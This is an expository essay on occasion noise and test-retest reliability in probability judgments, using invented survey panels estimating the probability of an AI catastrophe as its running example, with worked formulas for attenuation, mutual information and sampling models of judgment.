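# Occasion noise and test-retest reliability in probability judgments, with estimates of AI catastrophe as the test case

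## What occasion noise and test-retest reliability are

Occasion noise is the variation in one person's answers to the same question when their information hasn't changed. Test-retest reliability is how well a group's second set of answers agrees with its first when a researcher asks the same people the same question twice. Both ideas grew out of mental testing, where psychologists wanted to know how far to trust a single exam score. They also apply to probability judgments, such as answers to "how likely is a recession next year?" Estimates of the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe are a hard test case because they can range from 0.01% to 50% and nobody can yet check them against what happened.

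Suppose someone puts the probability of an AI catastrophe this century at 10%. A month later, having learned nothing relevant, she says 15%. She might not notice the difference, and if someone pointed it out, she might struggle to say which figure she really meant. *An Approach to Mental Test Theory* (Lord, 2025), an older essay that Cambridge University Press put online that year, makes the same observation about exam scores, which might just as well have been different if the candidate had guessed differently or slept better the night before.

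### An answer as a measurement

Wallsten and Budescu (1983), in *Encoding Subjective Probabilities*, argued that the theory psychologists built for tests can also serve as a framework for evaluating probability judgments. Its core is one line:

answer = considered judgment + occasion noise

The textbook equation for a person's answer on one occasion is X = T + E, where X is the answer, T is the "true score" and E is the error. Here the true score is the person's considered judgment, which is the average answer they would give over many independent occasions with the same information.

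Nobody can collect those answers. A person who hears the same question twenty times in an afternoon will remember her earlier replies, get tired, or start to think harder. Borsboom (2017), in *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, describes how test theorists got around this with a thought experiment taken from the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld. An interviewer asks a Mr. Brown whether he favours the United Nations, washes his brain, and asks again, many times over. Mr. Brown is unsure of his view, so he sometimes says yes and sometimes no, and the proportion of yes answers is his true score. Borsboom adds that the brainwashing has to put Mr. Brown back completely, even to the same point in time, or the interviewer is not repeating the same measurement.

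In this model, occasion noise averages to zero by definition, because test theory defines the true score as the average of the answers. Astronomers who measured a planet's position many times also expected their errors to cancel, but that was an assumption about telescopes and weather, and it could have been false.

The considered judgment may therefore be wrong. Borsboom describes a diagnostic test that detects Alzheimer's disease in 80% of the patients who have it and misses the rest through random equipment failures. If a positive diagnosis is scored as 1 and a negative one as 0, a patient with the disease has a true score of 0.8, although the correct score for her is 1. For estimates of quantities, Yaniv (2012) splits an answer into the truth, a constant bias and random error; the considered judgment is the truth plus the bias. Someone who says 2% on every occasion, about an event that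 deserves 30%, has no occasion noise but is badly mistaken. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, illustrate this with a team at a shooting range whose shots land systematically off target.

The definition of considered judgment requires only an average, which exists even if people have no settled view on something like AI catastrophe and make up a number when asked. That they may do so is a good reason not to read "considered judgment" as "what she really believes, deep down". Borsboom himself thinks the true score is best seen as a useful fiction, since it describes how a person would behave in an impossible series of situations. *Opinion Instability and Measurement Errors* (Zheng, 2024) recounts a similar dispute among opinion researchers. Some hold that people have settled attitudes which surveys record imperfectly, and others that people carry a mix of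 considerations and answer from whichever ones come to mind. The definition applies on either view. Whether the mind does produce its answers by sampling is a separate question.

### Level noise, stable pattern noise and occasion noise

The term "occasion noise" became widely known through *Noise* (2021), a book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the lawyer Cass Sunstein. Their subject is unwanted variability in judgments of the same problem, mostly in organisations: judges passing sentence, underwriters setting premiums. *Precision in the Face of Noise*, which applies the book to radiation oncology, sets out the arithmetic. Mean squared error equals bias² + noise², and the noise in a system of many judges splits again:

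system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Level noise is the variation between judges in their average answers. Pattern noise is the variation in how they respond to particular cases. Part of pattern noise is stable; for example, a judge may always be harsher than her colleagues on one kind of case. The rest is occasion noise, so pattern noise² = stable pattern noise² + occasion noise².

The table below illustrates this with invented figures. Two people each answer two questions twice, a month apart, with no new information in between.

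| Person | Recession next year: 1st answer | 2nd answer | Heat record next year: 1st answer | 2nd answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 42% | 48% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Ben | 12% | 18% | 43% | 47% | 30% |

Ana's answers average 20 points higher than Ben's, which is level noise. The gap between them averages 30 points for the recession but only 10 for the heat record, and this variation in the gap is stable pattern noise. Ana's changes from 42% to 48% on the recession and from 60% to 50% on the heat record are occasion noise.

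Two answers per cell are enough to separate stable pattern from occasion noise only roughly, because some of the occasion noise won't cancel and will look like stable pattern. Many studies of noise collect just one rating of each case from each judge, which makes the separation impossible. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) divides the variance in ratings of published research among the papers, the journals, the judges' overall levels, the weights that individual judges put on a paper's characteristics, and a residual. Differences between judges accounted for more of the variance than differences between papers did, across the model specifications tested. In a split of this kind, occasion noise ends up in the residual with everything else the model leaves out, unless some judges rate the same paper twice.

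Level noise and stable pattern noise don't require randomness. *Assessing judges' use and awareness of cognitive heuristic decision-making* repeats the point that two judges who each follow a fixed rule will still produce noise if their rules differ. Occasion noise arises within one person, as when a radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different days, an example from strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. A change in judgment counts as occasion noise only if the person had the same information both times. In an example that The Conversation takes from Kahneman's book, a fingerprint analyst examines the same print on two days and calls it a match, then inconclusive. If the analyst had only the print to go on, the change is noise. If someone had mentioned in between what the ballistics evidence suggested, the change has a cause outside the print, and the article counts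 it as bias.

Kahneman and his co-authors count the steady disagreement between Ana and Ben as part of the problem, because a defendant's sentence should not depend on which judge is on duty. For anyone who wants to know what Ana and Ben each think, that disagreement is what the questions are meant to measure, and only occasion noise is error. Psychologists use the word "reliability" in line with this second view. When a survey contains a single question, such as the probability of AI catastrophe, level noise and stable pattern noise merge into one quantity, the stable differences between people.

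### Probabilities and log-odds

Measuring occasion noise or test-retest reliability requires choosing a scale. Suppose one person's estimate moves from 0.01% to 1%, and another's from 40% to 50%. The first changes by about one percentage point and the second by ten. Yet the first person now considers the event about a hundred times as likely, a change that would matter to an insurer. If answers run from 0.01% to 50%, a calculation in percentage points mostly reflects changes by the people near the top, and everyone below 1% looks almost perfectly consistent.

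Log-odds correct for this. The odds of an event are p/(1−p), so that 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

| Probability | 0.01% | 1% | 2% | 10% | 50% | 51% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −9.21 | −4.60 | −3.89 | −2.20 | 0 | 0.04 |

On the log-odds scale, the step from 1% to 2% is 0.70 and the step from 50% to 51% is 0.04. The person who went from 0.01% to 1% moved by 4.6, and the person who went from 40% to 50% moved by 0.4.

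The log-odds scale has drawbacks. Answers of exactly 0% or 100% have infinite log-odds, so a researcher must drop them or replace them with something like 0.01%, and the replacement can affect the result. Very small answers may also differ for trivial reasons, such as one person rounding to 0.1% and another to 0.01%. The considered judgment itself depends somewhat on the scale. If someone's log-odds vary around the value for 10% with a standard deviation of 0.7, the plain average of her percentages is closer to 12%, because her high answers lie further above 10% than her low ones lie below it. From here on, "considered judgment" means the average on the log-odds scale.

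### Reliability, and an invented panel

Reliability is the share of the variance in a set of answers that comes from considered judgments and not from occasion noise:

reliability = variance of considered judgments / (variance of considered judgments + variance of occasion noise)

Test-retest reliability lies between 0 and 1. Researchers care about it because reliability is necessary for validity, the strength of the relation between the answers and what they should measure (Whitcomb, Önkal and colleagues, 1993, *An evaluation of the reliability of probability judgments across response modes*).

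An invented panel will serve as the running example. Its members estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. On the log-odds scale their considered judgments differ from person to person with a standard deviation of 1.5, and each person's occasion noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.7. **These two figures are made up for illustration and describe no real survey.** The variances are 1.5² = 2.25 and 0.7² = 0.49, so

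reliability = 2.25 / (2.25 + 0.49) = 2.25 / 2.74 = 0.82

This is a respectable reliability by the usual standards of psychological testing. But reliability depends on the group as well as the question, and Borsboom stresses that the same instrument can have quite different reliabilities in different populations. If the panel's organiser had recruited people who agree more, with considered judgments that vary by 0.75 instead of 1.5, the reliability would fall to 0.53, even though each member would be exactly as noisy as before. For a single person, reliability is trivially zero, because one considered judgment has no variance.

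A reliability coefficient depends on both measurement error and how much people's opinions differ. Zheng analysed five waves of survey answers from American college students, collected between 1996 and 2000, and found that political attitudes were more reliable among White students than among Latino and Asian American students. The White students' answers had less measurement error, but their opinions were also more spread out, across two partisan camps, while most Latino students leaned towards the Democrats. A low coefficient for a group of like-minded AI researchers could likewise mean that their estimates are noisy, that their views differ little, or both.

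### What a test-retest correlation assumes

Researchers can't observe considered judgments, so they can't compute reliability directly from its definition. Instead, they usually ask everyone twice and correlate the answers. The two answers can be written as T + E₁ and T + E₂. If the errors are uncorrelated with each other and with T, the covariance of the answers equals the variance of T. The correlation is this covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. If people are as noisy the second time as the first, the standard deviations are equal and the correlation equals the reliability. For the invented panel, the expected correlation is 0.82.

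Each of these conditions can fail. People must have the same information on both occasions, or at least the same considered judgment. If news arrives in between and moves people by different amounts, the correlation drops, and the researcher will mistake changes of mind for noise. In the invented panel, independent changes with a standard deviation of 1 would lower the correlation from 0.82 to 0.70, even if occasion noise stayed the same. A change that everyone shares has no effect on the correlation. If every member had moved up by 1 on the log-odds scale, so that 10% became 23%, it would still be 0.82. Borsboom concludes that the "stability" such a coefficient measures can only be the stability of people's order.

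The errors must also be independent. Ariely, Au and colleagues (2000), in *The effects of averaging subjective probability estimates between and within judges*, make the same simplifying assumption, that estimates differ only by independent error terms, to predict what averaging does. The assumption fails if a gloomy week covers both sittings, or if people remember their first answers. A person who recalls that she said 10% and says 10% again repeats her first error along with her considered judgment. If the errors on the two occasions correlate at 0.5, the panel's test-retest correlation rises to 0.91, even though nobody has become less noisy.

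These failures have opposite effects, which makes the interval between tests hard to choose. People remember their answers after an hour, but the world has changed after a year. Borsboom finds nothing in the theory that settles whether the right interval is a day, a month or a year, or whether it is the same for every group and question. He calls inferring reliability from a real test-retest correlation "a substantial leap of faith". That seems a little harsh for a question on which little happens in a month and few people remember what they wrote, but it is probably fair for AI risk, where a month can bring a good deal of news.

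### How far one person's answers move

Suppose the assumptions do hold and the panel's organiser reports a correlation of 0.82. It would be natural to infer that the members' answers hardly change. The standard error of measurement, which is the standard deviation of one person's answers around their considered judgment, is the better guide here:

standard error of measurement = standard deviation of all answers × √(1 − reliability)

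For the panel this is 1.66 × √0.18, or 0.7, which is just the occasion noise that went in. With real data, one can also estimate occasion noise by dividing the standard deviation of the changes between two sittings by √2, again assuming that the errors are independent and equally large.

For a member whose considered judgment is 10%, or −2.20 in log-odds, one standard error below is −2.90 (5%) and one standard error above is −1.50 (18%). Assuming normally distributed errors, she will answer below 5% or above 18% about a third of the time, even without any new information. 95% of her answers will fall between about 3% and 30%.

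The difference between a person's answers at two sittings varies more than a single answer does, because both answers are noisy. Its standard deviation is 0.7 × √2, or 0.99, so close to half of the panel will at least double or halve their odds. For someone who first said 10%, that means a second answer of 18% or more, or of about 5% or less.

The correlation stays high despite occasion noise because the panel's considered judgments are so spread out. If their median is 10%, about a third of them lie below 2.4% or above 33%, and occasion noise rarely moves a member from one extreme to the other. The order of members with similar judgments is much less stable. If one member's considered judgment is 5% and another's is 10%, and each is asked once, the 5% member will give the higher number more than one time in five.

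## Why reliability limits what an estimate can tell us

People who collect probability estimates usually want to relate them to something else. The organiser of the invented panel might want to know whether members who think an AI catastrophe is more likely also favour stricter regulation. Someone who runs a forecasting tournament wants to know whether the events people call likely actually happen. Occasion noise weakens both relations, and we can calculate by how much if we know the reliability of the estimates.

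In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman showed how reliability limits what a measurement can tell us. As Revelle (2014) recounts in *Charles Spearman*, Spearman's paper "The proof and measurement of association between two things" divided a score into a true score and an error. Earlier studies had failed to find correlations between simple mental tests and ratings of intelligence, and Spearman concluded that much of the fault lay with poor measurement. His formula met with a good deal of opposition. Spearman (1910) replied that a correlation has little scientific value if it depends as much on how well someone measured two things as on the things themselves.

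### The attenuation formula

Let X be a person's answer, T her considered judgment and E the occasion noise, so that X = T + E. Let Y be the variable the researcher wants to relate to the answers, such as how strict a regulation each member favours, or whether each event happened, coded as 1 or 0. The derivation assumes that E is uncorrelated with both T and Y.

1. Since X = T + E, cov(X,Y) = cov(T,Y) + cov(E,Y).
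2. The last term is zero, so cov(X,Y) = cov(T,Y).
3. A correlation is a covariance divided by both standard deviations, so corr(X,Y) = cov(T,Y) / (σ_X σ_Y).
4. Multiplying and dividing by σ_T gives corr(X,Y) = corr(T,Y) × σ_T/σ_X.
5. Since E has no covariance with T, σ_X² = σ_T² + σ_E². The ratio σ_T²/σ_X² is therefore the reliability R, and σ_T/σ_X is its square root.

The result is

corr(X,Y) = corr(T,Y) × √R

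Noise doesn't change the covariance (step 2). It lowers the correlation only because it adds variance to the answers that is unrelated to Y.

No correlation can exceed 1, so under these assumptions the answers can't have a correlation above √R with anything else. If the reliability, R, is 0.72, the limit is √0.72, or about 0.85. If the considered judgments correlate at 0.40 with support for strict regulation, the organiser will see a correlation of 0.40 × 0.85 = 0.34.

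Replacing Y with T shows that √R is also the correlation between people's answers and their own considered judgments. *Understanding Measurement Precision from a Regression Perspective* (2024) lists the square of this correlation as one of the equivalent definitions of reliability, along with the variance ratio and the correlation between two parallel scores. Answers can correlate more strongly with an outcome (up to 0.85) than with a repeat of themselves (0.72) because the repeat also contains occasion noise, so the factor √0.72 applies twice. A record of whether it rained contains no occasion noise, so the factor applies only once.

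Many of the variables a researcher might use as Y are noisy too. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the general formula, which multiplies the true correlation by √(R_X × R_Y) to get the observed one. If the members' views on regulation have a reliability of only 0.60, the organiser will see a correlation of 0.40 × √(0.72 × 0.60), or 0.26.

Researchers often reverse this calculation, dividing the observed correlation by the square root to estimate the true one. Schmidt and Hunter (1999) point out that the formula is exact for a whole population, but that in a sample every quantity in it carries sampling error. Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, repeats the psychologist Paul Muchinsky's warning that the correction does not change the quality of the measures or their predictive power. An organiser who sees 0.34 may infer that the considered judgments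 correlate at 0.40 with views on regulation, but she must still predict from the noisy answers.

Recruiting more people will not by itself remove the gap between the observed and the true correlation, as the textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* notes. A larger panel does make a weak correlation easier to detect, and the organiser would need about 40% more members to detect a correlation of 0.34 as dependably as one of 0.40. But she would then have a more precise estimate of 0.34. To get closer to 0.40, she would have to ask each member more than once and average the answers.

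The assumption that the noise is unrelated to Y seems safe when Y is an event in the outside world. If someone sleeps badly in March and gives a gloomy answer, that has no bearing on whether there is a recession in November. The assumption about T is less obvious. On a scale from 0% to 100%, a person who really believes 0% can err only upwards, and a person who really believes 100% can err only downwards. *Reliability of a probabilistic knowledge structure* makes this argument about test scores. If the true score exists apart from the answers, the error will generally correlate negatively with it, and the reliability ratio no longer has a clear upper bound. Defining the true score as the average answer avoids this problem because the error is then uncorrelated with the true score, as Liu, Pek and Maydeu-Olivares (2024) set out in *On a General Theoretical Framework of Reliability*. But the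 ceiling then applies to people's average answers, which may differ from what they really believe.

### The same limit in bits

Correlations describe groups, so they are an awkward way to express how much someone learns from one answer. Mutual information is a more direct measure. It is the average reduction in uncertainty about one quantity from learning another, and it is measured in bits. One bit is what a person learns from the result of a fair coin toss.

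Mutual information and reliability are linked by a formula that Liu and colleagues take from earlier statistical work. For normally distributed variables, 1 − exp(−2M) equals the squared correlation, where M is the mutual information in natural units. The squared correlation between an answer and the considered judgment behind it is R, so

1 − exp(−2M) = R

M = −½ ln(1 − R)

or, in bits, −½ log₂(1 − R). At R = 0.72 this is 0.9 bits, and for the invented panel, with R = 0.82, it is 1.2 bits.

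These numbers are small. If someone told the organiser, without error, whether a member's considered judgment lay in the upper or lower half of the group, she would learn exactly one bit. At a reliability of 0.72, she learns slightly less than that from the member's actual percentage.

The same figure also follows from the spread of the panel. Before a member answers, the organiser knows only that considered judgments vary across the panel with a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds. After she hears one answer, her uncertainty about that member's considered judgment has a standard deviation of 0.63 (her best guess lies a little closer to the panel's average than the answer does). Her uncertainty has shrunk by a factor of 2.4, which has a base-2 logarithm of about 1.2.

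| Reliability | Ceiling on correlations | A true correlation of 0.40 appears as | Bits about the considered judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.3 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.5 |
| 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.9 |
| 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.36 | 1.2 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 1.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 3.3 |

*A standard for test reliability in group research* observes that raising reliability above 0.80 does little for the correlations in a study, and the middle columns show the same pattern. The last column keeps rising because each further bit comes from cutting the noise's share of the variance, 1 − R, to a quarter of its previous value. A reliability of 0.82 may therefore be high enough to find out whether worried people favour regulation, but still poor for finding out what a particular person thinks.

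Mutual information also has an advantage when people disagree about scales. Liu and colleagues show that it stays the same under any invertible rescaling of the scores, while Pearson correlations stay the same only under linear rescaling. The organiser therefore learns the same 1.2 bits whether she records percentages or log-odds, although her test-retest correlation will differ between the two. In the formula, she has to use the R calculated on the scale where the answers are roughly normal, which is log-odds for the invented panel.

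If the noise is normal, the formula gives an upper limit on how much information an answer carries about the considered judgment, because no other distribution of considered judgments with the same reliability would let it carry more. Rounding answers to the nearest 10% reduces the information further. If the noise is very irregular, an answer can carry more information than the formula allows. For example, if people repeated themselves exactly nine times out of ten and gave a wild answer the tenth time, the wild answers might greatly lower the reliability, but most answers would still reveal the considered judgment exactly. Real respondents probably fall between this example and normal noise, since many people do give the same round number twice.

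### Reliable answers that are wrong

Reliability only sets an upper limit on how good an answer can be. Answers with a reliability of 0.99 can still be unrelated to anything of interest. The Carnegie Foundation's *A Little Test Theory* gives the deliberately silly example of using the length of a person's right index finger to measure their vocabulary. Two rounds of measurement would rank people of the same age in almost the same order, but would reveal nothing about which of them know more words.

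A less silly case is the person who says 2% every time about an event that deserves 30%.

Another kind of repeatable error comes from the answer scale. *Measurement Errors in Probability Judgments* used data from two studies to compare a 0 to 100 probability scale with two seven-point rating scales for reporting uncertainty. The rating scales were consistently as reliable as the probability scale. The probability scale had more random error but also more systematic method variance, meaning differences between people in how they use the scale rather than in how uncertain they are. For example, one person may write 50 whenever she has no idea, and another may never go below 5.

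Habits like these persist across occasions, so they count as part of the considered judgment and raise the reliability. Suppose that in the invented panel a third of the variance in considered judgments, 0.75 out of 2.25, comes from such habits. The reliability is still 0.82, but only 1.5 of the total variance of 2.74 reflects how likely members think a catastrophe is. The ceiling on the estimates' correlation with anything related to members' opinions but not their habits is therefore √(1.5/2.74), or 0.74, instead of 0.91. A researcher would have to ask the question in another format as well to detect the difference, because repeating it in the same format would not reveal it.

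### Correlated errors

A mood passes, unlike a habit with the scale, but it can still distort the calculation if it lasts long enough to affect two measurements. Raykov, Marcoulides and Patelis show that several basic results of test theory, including the attenuation correction and the upper bound on validity, no longer hold when the errors of the two measures are correlated.

This matters most when a survey collects both measures in one sitting. Suppose the panel's organiser asks about catastrophe and regulation on the same afternoon, both answers have a reliability of 0.72, and the considered judgments correlate at 0.40. With independent errors, she would observe a correlation of 0.40 × 0.72 = 0.29. If a gloomy afternoon pushes both answers up, so that their errors correlate at 0.5, this adds 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.14. The observed correlation is then 0.43, so noise has raised it above its true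 value. Even if the considered judgments were uncorrelated, she would still observe a correlation of 0.14.

Errors that persist between sittings inflate the test-retest correlation, so they also lead the organiser to set the ceiling too high. Raykov and colleagues show that the usual covariance analysis cannot detect these errors with two measures of the same true score whose error variances are equal. This is because the organiser observes only two numbers, the variance of the answers and their covariance across sittings, but needs three: the variance of the considered judgments, the variance of the noise and the covariance of the noise between sittings.

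In the invented panel, the answers have a variance of 2.74 and a covariance of 2.25 between sittings. These figures fit the panel as described, with independent noise and a reliability of 0.82. They fit equally well if the considered judgments have a variance of 2.00 and the noise has a variance of 0.74 and a covariance of 0.25 between sittings. The reliability would then be 0.73 and the ceiling 0.85. The two sets of answers cannot distinguish these cases, so anyone who quotes a ceiling needs other evidence that the noise is independent, such as a long gap between sittings or signs that people forgot what they wrote.

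### Why a ceiling doesn't transfer between groups

If the standard deviation of the hypothetical panel members' considered judgments were halved, the reliability of their answers would fall from 0.82 to 0.53. The maximum correlation between their answers and any other measure would fall from 0.91 to 0.73, and one answer would give about 0.5 bits of information about a member's considered judgment instead of 1.2.

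A narrow group also lowers the observed correlation in a second way, which applies even without noise. *Typology of Deflation-Corrected Estimators of Reliability* recounts that the statistician Karl Pearson had already noticed that correlations are smaller when a sample covers only part of a variable's range. Suppose that considered judgments in the wide panel correlate at 0.40 with support for strict regulation, and that the organiser then picks a narrower panel in which those judgments vary half as much. If the relation between the two is otherwise the same, the true correlation in the narrower panel is 0.21. Multiplying by the lower ceiling of 0.73 gives an observed correlation of 0.16, against 0.36 in the wide panel. A reader who compared the two observed correlations might well conclude, wrongly, that the members of the narrow panel don't act on their beliefs or that they answer carelessly.

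It follows that nobody should take a reliability of 0.72 from a study of, say, the general public and apply it to a group of machine-learning researchers. What might carry over is the size of the occasion noise, if there is some reason to think the two groups are equally noisy. In that case the reliability in the new group is

R_new = 1 − (1 − R_old) × (old variance of answers / new variance of answers)

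For the narrower panel, the formula gives 1 − 0.18 × (2.74/1.05) = 0.53, the same as before. Specialists may be less noisy than the public because they have thought about the question before, or noisier because they are weighing more arguments. The formula can't be used to determine which.

### One person on many questions, and many people on one

Two different coefficients go by the name of reliability in research on probability judgment, and both have a ceiling. They are easy to confuse.

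Suppose Ana answers 200 questions about next year and answers them again some weeks later. A researcher can correlate her first answers with her second across the questions. This correlation, the across-questions reliability, is the share of the variance in her answers that comes from differences in her considered judgments about the events. The natural choice for Y is whether each event happened, and the validity correlation then measures how well Ana tells likely events from unlikely ones.

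Suppose 200 people answer one question twice, and a researcher correlates the first and second answers across people. This across-people reliability is the share of the variance that comes from differences in people's considered judgments about the event. It limits how well the researcher can use the answers to tell people apart. The natural Y here is something that differs between people, such as their profession or their views on regulation.

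The same amount of occasion noise can produce very different coefficients. The figures below are also invented. Ana's questions range from near-certainties to long shots, while the 200 people roughly agree on the chance of a recession.

| | One person, many questions | Many people, one question |
|---|---|---|
| Occasion noise (standard deviation, log-odds) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Spread of considered judgments | 2.0 | 0.4 |
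| Reliability | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| Ceiling | 0.94 | 0.50 |

With these figures, forecasters' answers on recession mostly don't identify the optimists among them, even though the forecasters have a reliability of 0.89. Conversely, if each member of a group answers every question with their own favourite number, the group will have a high reliability across people on any one question, but no member's answers will distinguish one event from another.

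√R usually overstates the correlation a person can achieve across many questions, because even excellent considered judgments don't correlate perfectly with events. Suppose a forecaster's considered judgment is 20% for half of the questions and 80% for the other half, and these chances are exactly right. Events with a 20% chance sometimes happen, and this unpredictability lowers the correlation between her considered judgments and the outcomes from 1 to 0.60. If her answers have a reliability of 0.72, noise lowers the correlation by much less, to 0.60 × √0.72, or about 0.51.

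Constant bias also leaves both coefficients, and the correlation with the outcomes, unchanged. That may not matter to someone who only wants to know which of several risks is largest, but people asking about AI catastrophe usually want to know whether the risk is 10% or 23%, and then the bias matters a great deal.

### An event that happens only once

An AI catastrophe this century either happens or doesn't. If 200 people estimate its probability, the outcome will be the same for all of them, recorded as 200 ones or 200 zeros. Its standard deviation is therefore zero, and so is its covariance with their estimates. Calculating the correlation would mean dividing zero by zero, so the validity correlation for this question is undefined and will remain so even after the outcome is known.

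If no catastrophe happens, scoring the answers afterwards gives a person who said 1% a Brier score of 0.0001 and a person who said 30% a score of 0.09. But the ranking depends only on how low each person's number was, so someone who reasoned well from the evidence to 10% ranks below someone who wrote down 0% without thinking about it.

Researchers can get some variance back by putting the question into a larger set. They could ask the same people about hundreds of events that resolve within a year or two, measure how strongly each person's answers correlate with the outcomes, and give more weight to the best performers' estimates. This approach is reasonable and arguably the best available, but it assumes that whatever makes someone good at forecasting elections or benchmark scores also makes them good at forecasting an unprecedented event decades away. Test-retest data cannot support that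 assumption, because someone could be highly reliable on both kinds of question and good at only one of them.

### What the ceiling still means for a single event

If answers have reliability R, their correlation with people's considered judgments is √R, and an answer carries −½ log₂(1 − R) bits of information about the considered judgment. Neither quantity depends on whether the event happens. So even for an unrepeated event, reliability limits how much someone can learn about what a speaker thinks from the number she gives.

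This also limits what someone can learn about the event from the number. Suppose an official with no view of his own asks a member of the panel for her estimate. He can learn about the risk from it only because her knowledge and reasoning shaped her considered judgment, which in turn shaped her answer. The occasion noise in her answer has nothing to do with AI. He therefore can't learn more about the catastrophe from her answer than he would from her considered judgment. He also can't learn more about the catastrophe from her answer than he learns from it about that judgment.

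By itself, a limit of 1.2 bits does little to constrain evidence about a yes-or-no event, because if the official starts at 10%, his whole uncertainty about whether the catastrophe will happen is only 0.47 bits. Information theory gives a stronger result when considered judgments and noise are both normally distributed. The speaker's answer then carries at most a fraction R of the information about the event that her considered judgment carried. At a reliability of 0.72, at least 28% of that information is lost, and there may have been little or none to begin with.

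For a single speaker, the spread in the reliability formula must be the listener's uncertainty about her considered judgment before she speaks. If the official knows only that she belongs to the invented panel, that spread is the panel's, and her answer gives him 1.2 bits about what she thinks. Her answer gives him only about 0.2 bits if he has read her papers and already expects her considered judgment to be between 5% and 20%, because the same noise is now larger than the range of views he was trying to choose between.

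The ceiling applies only to what the number itself can tell us. If the speaker also explains why she thinks a catastrophe is likely, the official can examine her argument himself, and its soundness does not depend on whether she wrote 10% or 15% that afternoon.

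## Why the same person gives different probabilities

A person may give a different probability when asked the same question again, even if she has learned nothing in between. Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Noise in Cognition* that most of this variation arises in the thinking that produces the number. Psychologists have often modelled it instead as error added after a person has worked out a definite number, through inattention or an unsteady hand on the mouse. Among other evidence, the paper describes an experiment in which people combined several uncertain cues and met the same problems more than once. About two thirds of the noise in their behaviour came from randomness in the inference itself.

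For probability judgments, the best-developed version of this idea is that people answer from a small random sample of what they know.

### Judging by a handful of instances

Suppose a researcher asks Ana how likely it is to rain on a random day in England. According to the sampling account, she recalls a few days and reports the proportion that were rainy. If she recalls three days and one was rainy, she says 33%. An hour later, her memory of English weather hasn't changed, but she recalls three other days, two of them rainy, and says 67%.

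Let P be the proportion of rainy days in the whole store of memories that Ana draws on, N the number of days she samples, and S the number of those on which it rained. P describes the contents of her mind, so it may differ from how often it actually rains. If she draws the days independently, S has a binomial distribution with variance NP(1−P). Her answer is S/N, and dividing a quantity by N divides its variance by N², so

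variance of answers = P(1−P)/N

With N = 3 and P = 50%, her answers have a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. She would have to sample four times as many days to halve it.

The formula also predicts that the variance of people's answers is largest at P = 50% and falls to zero at both ends, because someone whose memory holds no rainy days can't draw one. A plot of the variance of people's repeated answers against their mean should therefore form an upside-down U. The older picture, a definite number plus an error of constant size, predicts a flat line, apart from a drop at the edges where the scale stops.

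Costello and Watts (2018), in *Probability Theory Plus Noise*, argue that the account also covers events people have not seen before, because memory constructs events as well as storing them, and remembering the past and imagining the future are very similar mental processes. Someone judging a future event would then imagine several ways things could go and count those in which it happens.

### Why answers drift towards 50%

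Sampling alone makes answers vary but doesn't bias them, because the average of S/N is P. But Costello and Watts cite studies of causes of death, events in a video game and symbols in a sequence, and in all of them people overestimated what was rare and underestimated what was common. To explain this, a sampling model must also include something that pulls estimates towards the middle.

Costello and Watts suppose that people sometimes misread the instances they recall. When Ana draws a rainy day from memory, she has a probability d of counting it as dry, and the same probability of counting a dry day as rainy. The chance that any one draw counts as rain is then

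(1−d)P + d(1−P) = (1−2d)P + d

and this is also her average answer. With d = 0.08, an event that makes up 5% of her memories gets an average answer of 12%, and one that makes up 95% gets 88%. The misreadings favour neither side. But if 95% of the days are dry, she has far more dry days to mistake for rainy ones than the reverse.

If such errors cause the bias, it should disappear when answers are combined so that the d's cancel. Probability theory requires that P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) equal zero. Each of the four answers includes the same extra d, which is added twice and subtracted twice. Costello and Watts report that in several experiments this combination of people's answers averaged about zero, although the separate answers were biased.

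Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, offer a different explanation of the same bias. In their model people count correctly but distrust a small sample, and with good reason. Someone who draws a single red ball from an urn would be foolish to conclude that every ball in it is red. So the person adds b imaginary instances to each side before reporting a proportion:

answer = (S + b)/(N + 2b)

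With one red ball and b = 1, the answer is 67% instead of 100%. The value of b represents the person's prior, or general expectation about probabilities. If b is below 1, she expects most events to be either very likely or very unlikely, but her answers still move towards 50%.

The average answer in this model is (NP + b)/(N + 2b). If d = b/(N + 2b), this equals (1−2d)P + d, which is also the average that misreading produces. So no amount of data on people's average answers to simple questions could separate the two models.

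The variance can separate them. Write m for a person's average answer. Misreading happens before the count, so the person in effect draws from a store in which the proportion is m, and her answers have variance m(1−m)/N. The Bayesian adjustment happens after the count and squeezes all possible answers together by a factor of 1−2d. The variance is then (1−2d)²P(1−P)/N, and replacing P with (m−d)/(1−2d) gives

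variance of answers = m(1−m)/N − d(1−d)/N

In both models, the variance of repeated estimates plotted against m(1−m) is a straight line with slope 1/N. The line passes through the origin in the misreading model and crosses the vertical axis below zero in the Bayesian sampler.

### Four experiments with students

Sundh, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments*, looked for this difference in four data sets, two of them from the earlier work on the Bayesian sampler. Most participants were students at the University of Warwick. Three of the experiments asked about the weather on a random day in England. The fourth, run online in April and May 2021, asked about future events such as an early UK general election or a second term for Joe Biden. Questions also covered combinations of events, such as the chance of rain on a cold day.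 Participants answered each question three times in a session of 30 to 40 minutes, and the researchers computed the mean and variance of each person's three answers.

| Experiment | People | Subject | Fitted N | Fitted b | d | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | Weather | 2.7 | 0.24 | 0.08 | −0.026 |
| 2 | 84 | Weather | 6.7 | 0.35 | 0.05 | −0.007 |
| 3 | 69 | Weather | 3.1 | 0.29 | 0.08 | −0.024 |
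| 4 | 111 | Future events | 6.4 | 0.29 | 0.04 | −0.006 |

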